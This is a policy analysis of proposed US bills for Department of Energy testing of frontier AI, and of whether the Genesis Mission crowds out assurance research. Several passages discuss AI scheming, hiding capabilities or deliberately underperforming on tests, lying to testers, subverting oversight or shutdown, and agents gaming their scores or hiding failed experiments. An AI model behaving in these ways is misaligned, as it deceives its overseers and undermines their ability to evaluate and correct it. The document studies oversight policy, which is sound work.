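In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to do that many. Most scientific models are far smaller, so the bill is aimed at AI companies rather than laboratories.

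Developers would have to take part in the program and give the Department whatever it needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Department would have 90 days to set up the program, which would run classified tests, use red teams as skilled as serious attackers and recommend ways to contain dangerous systems. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

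The bill treats both loss of control and scheming as "adverse AI incidents" whose likelihood the Department must measure. A loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
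- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

The fifth item is almost exactly misalignment, but the first two are broad enough to include trivial errors. A chatbot that writes 210 words when a user asks for 200 has behaved contrary to its instructions. The Department would need a narrower working definition, or ordinary mistakes would make up most of its incidents. The definition of scheming is more useful. It covers deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities, so it would include a model that deliberately did badly on NNSA's nuclear tests.

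A company that cooperated with the program could release a model that failed the tests, even one that lied to its testers in half of all trials. The blog Chemical Facility Security News acknowledges in *Review* (2025) that the Department would have no power to regulate developers, but calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because it penalizes withholding information. It also predicts that the program would turn into active regulation. This is plausible because the Secretary would have to recommend standards and licensing requirements and propose options for superintelligence that could include nationalization. But Congress would have to pass another law before any of these took effect.

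The ban on release also would not cover a company's internal tests, where a model can first get out of control. The duty to cooperate starts earlier, when a developer takes steps to begin training. The Department could therefore ask to examine an unreleased model, but it could not order the company to stop using it internally.

The bill has moved slowly. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but the AI industry would probably oppose it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote in September, citing recent hacks by AI agents. House Speaker Mike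 Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections.

In early December 2026 the bill was apparently still waiting for a vote. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the senators would then have to reintroduce it.

### A narrower bill about nuclear risks

In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, or ATOMIC Act (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would also create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, but only for nuclear risks. The table compares the two bills.

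| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | September 29, 2025 | July 27, 2026 |
| In charge | Secretary of Energy | NNSA, through the Secretary |
| Developers covered | Any whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Those that invested at least $2 billion in AI in five years |
| Risks tested | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs | Nuclear risks, including related deception |
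| First report to Congress | Within 360 days | Within one year |
| Duration | Seven years | Seven years |

The $2 billion threshold comes from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that a company could also qualify by using computing power of 10²⁶ operations per second. No computer is anywhere near that fast, so the limit is almost certainly on the total operations used in training, as in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

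The ATOMIC Act overlaps with research on misalignment less than its language suggests. In the Act, "loss of control" refers to losing control of nuclear weapons, materials or facilities, which could happen without any AI misbehaving. The Act also covers scheming, but only in connection with nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles. The program would therefore cover a model that hid its knowledge of bomb design from testers, but probably not a laboratory agent that hid failed battery tests.

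Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the Deseret News that the bill is about finding out what AI can do, and that lawmakers will discuss guardrails later. This modest goal may make the bill easier to pass. The bill would give NNSA a firmer legal basis for tests it has so far done through voluntary partnerships.

### Whether Energy is the right department

The main argument for basing a testing program at the Department of Energy is that the department already has much of what the program needs. The original 2024 FASST bill cited the laboratories' large scientific staff and their computers for classified and unclassified work. Maloy similarly points out that the laboratories have the world's leading experts on nuclear security. They also have long experience guarding secrets, which matters if companies must hand over model weights worth billions of dollars.

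The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could also be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But this supports using Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as much as using the laboratories. The center already coordinates federal testing and would have less to learn about deception.

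Other lawmakers have chosen other agencies. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that has Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, released a framework in October under which NIST would set the standards. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), one of the committee's Democratic aides suggested that national security experts should test for help with nuclear and biological weapons, while outside testers might be better at finding agents that deceive their operators or escape. The article adds that Cantwell could chair the committee again if Democrats win the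 Senate in November, which would give her framework more weight.

The aide's division fits the laboratories' record, since they know a great deal about weapons but have little visible research on misalignment. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give them 90 days to set up a program on both, but provides no new money. A full-time tester might cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year, so a staff of 50 would need $10 million to $20 million a year from other parts of the Department's budget. That money would be hard to find in Genesis because its goal is speed.

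The Department of Energy also has a conflict of interest. It promotes AI through Genesis with the help of AI companies, so a finding that one of those companies' models deceives its users could embarrass the Department and delay its own projects. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress broke the commission up, partly because critics doubted that one agency could do both jobs well. The promotional half, including the laboratories, later became part of the Department.

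The conflict is less serious for a program that only tests and reports than for a regulator. Putting NNSA in charge, as the ATOMIC Act does, would separate the testers from the Office of Science, which runs most of Genesis, though NNSA has Genesis projects of its own. Hawley and Blumenthal would require independent third-party assessments, but only "to the extent feasible". Making those assessments mandatory would be a better protection, particularly for models the laboratories themselves use.

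## Does the focus on faster science crowd out assurance research?

In its first year, the Genesis Mission probably took little money from existing assurance research. The two ASCR budget lines most likely to fund such research grew by a combined 11 percent. The risk is greater in fiscal 2027 because the Department of Energy has asked Congress to cut the same two lines by a combined 32 percent that year. The Mission may also discourage researchers from proposing assurance work, and more money alone would not fix that.

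### Three kinds of crowding out

Crowding out happens when one line of research shrinks because another takes something it needs. Suppose a mathematician at a national laboratory wants to study whether AI agents game their scores. The Department might not renew her grant because it has moved the money to Genesis. She might keep the grant but lose her best programmer to a fusion project and her supercomputer time to a team training a materials model. Or she might never write the proposal, because the year's biggest competition is for projects that speed up research and she expects reviewers to dislike her idea.

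| What Genesis might take | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Money | An assurance program's budget fell, and records show that the money went to Genesis |
| Staff and computing time | Assurance projects lost people to Genesis teams, or got less computing time after the Mission began |
| A place on the agenda | Researchers submitted fewer assurance proposals than before, or say they dropped or rewrote one to fit the call |

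Low spending on assurance does not show any of these by itself, because spending may have been just as low before Genesis.

### The argument for crowding out

Someone who thinks Genesis crowds out assurance research has to defend four premises:

1. The laboratories' resources are limited, and officials can move them from one kind of research to another.
2. Genesis is taking a growing share of them.
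3. Without Genesis, some of that share would have gone to assurance or misalignment research.
4. Genesis does not pay for equivalent research itself.

All four have to be true of the same kind of research. If Genesis takes money from work on error but pays for just as much work on error, the total does not shrink. If nobody would have funded work on misalignment anyway, Genesis did not displace it.

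### How far officials can move resources

Darío Gil, who leads the Mission, agrees that it is "limited by funding", as he told Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Computing time is also scarce. Scientists ask for three to ten times as much as Lawrence Berkeley's main computing center can provide each year, according to the Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 budget request, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*. In the main competition for time on the largest open supercomputers, at Oak Ridge and Argonne, demand for 2025 was three times the supply.

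Officials can move some of these resources easily. The Department of Energy's *Funding by Congressional Control* lists nearly all of ASCR's work, from mathematics grants to supercomputers, on a single line of $1.12 billion. The Department can probably shift money within ASCR more freely than between ASCR and nuclear physics, though Congress may attach conditions. People are harder to reassign. Although a specialist in uncertainty quantification could join a Genesis team within weeks, a nuclear physicist could not quickly take up research on deceptive agents.

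Genesis and assurance research do not compete for all of the same money. The White House's largest request for the Department's AI work in fiscal 2027 was $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, mostly to support three supercomputers. That money would have come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*), so it would not have reduced research grants. Even if Genesis absorbed every ASCR grant, a laboratory could still pay for a small assurance project from its discretionary fund.

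### The dispute over diverted research funds

Physicists were among the first to complain. In March 2026 the Office of Science announced that it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics programs. In *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (Cho 2026), all the physicists who discussed the merger expected Genesis to squeeze their budgets. Some thought the Department was merging the programs because it had lost too many staff to run both. Cho had reported in November 2025 that the Department might build its new AI and fusion offices from pieces of the Office of Science, but as of April 2026 it had announced no plan to do so.

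The most specific accusation comes from a weak source, the blog of a company that sells grant-writing tools. Almeida (2026), in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, wrote that Genesis was expected to take 10 percent from each Office of Science program, which would leave nuclear physics with nothing to renew the third or so of its grants that expired in fiscal 2026. Almeida does not explain where the 10 percent figure comes from or what it is a percentage of. The post also gives the cut in nuclear physics as about a third in one place and 18 percent in another.

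Ten percent of the Office's whole budget would be $825 million. That is far more than the "over $250 million" of Department money that Gil announced for the research awards in July, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Ten percent of the Office's research funding alone would be about $264 million, based on figures from the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the Office's budget. The second figure is close enough to make the claim plausible for research grants, but the match could be a coincidence because other offices also took part in the competition.

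Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis" in November. Ordinary grants have not stopped. In March the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $320 million for 217 university and industry projects in subjects such as materials science, nuclear physics and fusion.

The budget is better evidence than either side's statements. The table combines the Department of Energy's figures for its programs with the AI spending reported in its *Crosscuts*. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, the month before the Genesis Mission began.

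| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $8,240 million | $8,250 million | $7,139 million |
| AI work across the Office | $274 million | $373 million | $370 million |
| ASCR | $1,036 million | $1,116 million | $1,104 million |
| ASCR's applied mathematics research | $68 million | $75 million | $59 million |
| ASCR's computer science research | $77 million | $85 million | $51 million |

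AI's share of the Office's budget rose from 3.3 percent in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2026. The total barely grew, so funding for everything else fell by about $89 million, or 1.1 percent. The nuclear physics budget rose by $41 million, but spending on a new collider rose by $45 million. Funding for the rest of the program fell by $4 million, while funding for its AI work rose by $14 million. This fits the physicists' complaint that AI is taking money from other work, but the shift is much smaller than a third of the program.

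These figures could miss part of the shift. The Department planned to pay for the 2026 call partly with money left over from earlier years, which might otherwise have gone to ordinary grants. The Energy Sciences Coalition worries about relying too much on such funds for AI, and wants AI research to have steady funding that does not come at the expense of older long-term programs. On the other hand, the AI figures include physics projects that merely use AI, so some of the money that seems to have left physics still goes to physicists.

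Genesis is therefore probably taking a growing share of the Office's money. But taking money from nuclear physics does not reduce funding for assurance research, because nuclear physics grants were never likely to pay for research on whether AI is reliable.

### The budget lines that matter for assurance

ASCR's applied mathematics program pays for uncertainty quantification and for methods of "understanding" foundation models, which could include interpretability. Its computer science program covers software verification and testing, and cybersecurity for supercomputers. Both programs' budgets grew in 2026, so if Genesis took money from assurance research that year, it probably did so by changing which projects they funded.

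The 2027 request, by contrast, would cut the two programs by $51 million and add $41 million to two others inside ASCR, one for partnerships with other sciences and one for new computing technologies. The Department says the partnerships would invest more in AI and quantum research to support Genesis. It also attributes part of the cut in mathematics and computer science to moving some work into a "Department-wide AI initiative". The request is the clearest documentary evidence of money moving from basic computing research toward Genesis, though it does not list the projects that would move or end.

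The Energy Sciences Coalition warns that these cuts would stop or delay progress on many things, including the "trustworthy" use of AI. The coalition has an interest in making every cut sound harmful. But the Department says ASCR will expand its methods to "benchmark, verify, and validate" new AI in 2027. Both could be right if the testing moves into partnerships with other sciences while open-ended research on the mathematics behind it shrinks.

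The proposed cut would take $1.1 billion from the Office of Science, whose AI spending would also fall slightly. Most of the cut is not crowding out, because the money would leave the Office. A project that ended for this reason would have lost its funding to general budget cuts.

AI spending by the Department's cybersecurity and emergency response office fell from $33.5 million in 2025 to $25.5 million in 2026, and would fall to $17.8 million under the request. The money supports an AI testbed and work against hostile uses of AI. Part of it is for using AI to protect energy systems, which is not assurance, and nothing in the budget links the decline to Genesis. Still, AI spending rose in the Office of Science while it fell in an office that works mainly on security, as would be expected if faster science were crowding out assurance research.

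Congress may not accept the 2027 request. For 2026, the White House requested $7.09 billion for the Office of Science, a 14 percent cut, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress provided $8.25 billion. Wilkinson reports that both chambers have already rejected the $1.2 billion requested for the Office of AI and Quantum. A draft Senate bill would cap Genesis-related work in three of the Department's offices at about $468 million. The cap would limit the Mission, but it could also keep the Mission from displacing other research. The laboratories are operating at 2026 funding levels until at least December 11.

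### Staff and computing time

FedScoop reported in February that the Department is "rapidly building out multidisciplinary teams" for Genesis. Those teams need staff, and the laboratories may have fewer people to provide. Argonne and Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, offered employees buyouts after reductions in budgeted funding and changes in research priorities, according to WTTW News' *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop*. The Energy Sciences Coalition estimates that the 2027 request would remove more than 5,000 researchers from the Department's work. Budget cuts and Genesis would both leave fewer people for assurance, so a count of staff could not separate the two effects.

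In the best-documented cases, assurance staff who moved have stayed in assurance. Several researchers who developed Argonne's method for testing AI research assistants are now on ModCon's evaluation or best-practices teams. They still test AI, though they may have less freedom to choose what to study because ModCon exists to serve the Mission's models.

The evidence about computing time is stronger. In an April presentation about the 2026 call, the Department of Energy said it expected demand for its computers and data storage to exceed supply. It also planned to allocate computing time separately, after choosing the projects. An assurance team could therefore win an award and still have to wait for computing time.

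A shortage of computing time can weaken a test's conclusions. A team that sees no failures in all 3,000 trials of the stop-signal test can rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000. If it had computing time for only 1,000 trials, a perfect record would rule out only rates above about one in 330. Much other assurance work, such as checking an agent's paper against its records, needs little computing.

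Demand for the largest machines was already three times supply before Genesis. The Mission could relieve part of the shortage, since the Department plans to add three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, but it also creates demand. Gil told staff at Brookhaven in February that the gap between what researchers could use and what the Department had was "massive" (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Whether assurance teams get more or less computing time depends on how the Department ranks their requests against those of teams training large models.

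### Would the research have happened without Genesis?

ASCR leads 25 of the 99 focus areas in the 2026 Genesis call, and five of those 25 are about assurance. The 2026 call would be a retreat for ASCR only if more than a fifth of the subjects in its AI calls from 2023 to 2025 were about assurance.

Genesis seems unlikely to have crowded out assurance research, although the evidence about the years before it is indirect. Baker and colleagues listed none of ASCR's earlier calls under interpretability or robustness. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that some of the $320 million in awards the Department announced in December 2025 came from competitions it opened in 2024. Apart from AmSC, ModCon and the robotics projects, those awards mostly paid for preparing data and building models. The Department's preference for building AI over checking it therefore probably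 predates Genesis.

Counting subjects is a weak measure because ASCR could have spent most of its money on one of them. It would be better to compare the total amount each call awarded for assurance. If ASCR spent $15 million a year on assurance before Genesis, the ten small awards in July would be a poor replacement, even with five focus areas.

The case that the labs would have done more research without Genesis is even weaker for misalignment. Biden's 2024 memorandum set no deadline for AI safety research, and the FASST bill never became law, so Genesis could not have taken money from the program the bill would have created.

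A defender of the crowding-out argument could reply that 2024 is the wrong comparison. AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026, and members of both parties now want the Department to test models for deception. With $293 million to spend on AI in 2026 and no instruction to double the productivity of science, the Department might have put some of the money into misalignment research. This is plausible, but the executive order set only a minimum list of scientific fields, so officials could have added misalignment.

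The argument is more persuasive when applied to Congress's attention. Gil wants lawmakers to pass a bipartisan law making Genesis permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Congress rarely creates two large AI programs in one department, so a Genesis law could take the place of a successor to FASST. Whether this would hurt misalignment research depends on the law's text, since lawmakers could copy FASST's alignment section into it.

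### Does Genesis pay for equivalent research?

The push for faster science includes funding for at least some assurance research on error and attack. The July awards include ten assurance projects, ModCon has teams for evaluation and for safety and security, and many scientific projects have to validate their models. If the Department moved money from an ASCR grant on error margins to ModCon's evaluation team, total spending on assurance would stay the same.

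Assurance research could still get worse even if spending on it stays the same. The nine months of a Phase I project may be enough to build a tool that finds weaknesses in a power-grid model. They are probably not enough to develop a new theory of when error margins fail, especially for a team that must show results after six months. If projects of the first kind replaced work on the second, a mathematician who works on that theory would have good reason to see it as crowding out.

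The Mission pays for research similar to the work on error and attack that it might displace, which weakens the argument that it crowds out assurance research. The argument also has a problem for misalignment. Genesis has no known substitute for that research, but the Department was least likely to fund it without Genesis, so there was little to displace.

The 2027 budget request could change this for error and attack. If Congress agreed to cut funding for applied mathematics and computer science by a third, and the Mission replaced only the short-term testing, all four premises would hold for long-term research on reliability.

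### What researchers choose to propose

The Department chose its 278 July projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. If each application took a team 200 hours, researchers spent a million hours on them, or about 500 years of full-time work. Nearly all of that work went into subjects on the Department's list, which did not include misalignment. Some teams may have proposed misalignment research as work on autonomous laboratories. The number of applications in each focus area would help show whether researchers wanted to do more assurance work than the Department selected.

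Gil's standards for success encourage researchers to build AI systems. According to Zhang, Gil told Congress in December 2025 that he would judge the Mission by its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models and whether scientists adopt them. A laboratory manager who takes these standards seriously has more reason to support a team that trains a larger model than a team that finds the model unreliable, since that finding would probably reduce adoption.

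Large programs can also widen the range of ideas researchers consider. Alex Jentsch, a physicist at Brookhaven, told Zhang that Genesis had supported colleagues in exploring less obvious uses of AI. Jentsch said that researchers often stick to familiar methods because a new direction can be a career risk. For the same reason, a focus area on misalignment could have an effect beyond the work it funds, by showing young researchers that the Department considers the subject a legitimate use of their time.

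At July's average of 2.8 projects per area, such a focus area would cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million in Phase I awards, or at most 0.7 percent of the 2026 call. A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation for its absence. Officials may not have considered the subject, may have thought it did not fit a program about scientific gains, or may have left it to another agency. Any of these would be a decision about the agenda, not evidence that faster science requires less research on misalignment.

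### How Genesis could help assurance research

Genesis gives researchers resources that a small assurance program could hardly buy. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, and the Mission's consortium has grown to about 70 organizations, according to Wilkinson. Google alone promised $40 million in cloud computing credits and AI tokens, which pay for use of its models. The July projects will also produce dozens of agents that do real scientific work. Researchers could study whether these agents game their scores and have a robotic laboratory repeat any suspicious experiments.

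But most of this support is for the Mission's science, and someone still has to pay researchers to study the agents. A team can use credits to send a company's model a million test questions, but not to study its internal computations, which some research requires. A company that donates access to its model may also be reluctant to support a project meant to expose the model's flaws.

Another argument is that assurance will happen without a dedicated effort because scientists won't use models they can't trust. Gil counts adoption as a measure of success, so the Mission has a reason to care whether scientists trust its models. This incentive probably works well for visible errors. If a model predicts that a steel will survive and the steel swells in the first week of testing, scientists will stop using the model and its developers will have to improve it.

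The pressure is much weaker when users cannot see the failure. The hypothetical materials agent that requests easy tests would give its users what they seem to want, a long list of alloys that passed. Scientists may also adopt an AI tool despite doubts about its reliability if competitors are publishing twice as fast with it. Adoption is therefore a reason to expect work on error, but hardly a reason to expect work on misalignment or on attacks designed to escape notice.

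The Department's list of subjects is also temporary. The Department plans to update the topics and focus areas in fiscal 2027 for a second competition of both small and large awards, according to its notice of the 2026 call. Officials could add misalignment then without new legislation, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give them a reason to do so. If they leave it out again, it will be harder to attribute the omission to an oversight under a tight deadline.

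The planned update to the list may not add this subject, though. The competition also depends on money that Congress has not yet approved. Misalignment has no office of its own, and if the budget is tight, the offices that run particular sciences will probably defend their own subjects first.

Finally, misalignment research may belong at other agencies. The AI Action Plan gave DARPA the lead on interpretability and control, and Gil has promised Congress not to duplicate the work of the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation or NIST. DARPA can study deception in chatbots without a nuclear laboratory, so leaving the research to those agencies is a sensible use of limited money if they actually do it.

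The other agencies also have budget troubles. In July, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding will probably fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, has warned against treating Genesis as a substitute for agencies such as the National Science Foundation (Tech Policy Press, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Dividing the work among agencies leaves a gap if the agency assigned to a subject lacks the money to study it and a better-funded agency considers it someone else's job.

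Unlike DARPA, the Department also controls the laboratories where the agents will work. Outside researchers can test a copy of an agent in a simulation, but they need the Department's permission to examine its logs, repeat its experiments or watch what it does when a person interrupts it. DARPA could pay for the research while the Department provides access. The laboratories already do paid work for other agencies, so this would need no new kind of agreement.
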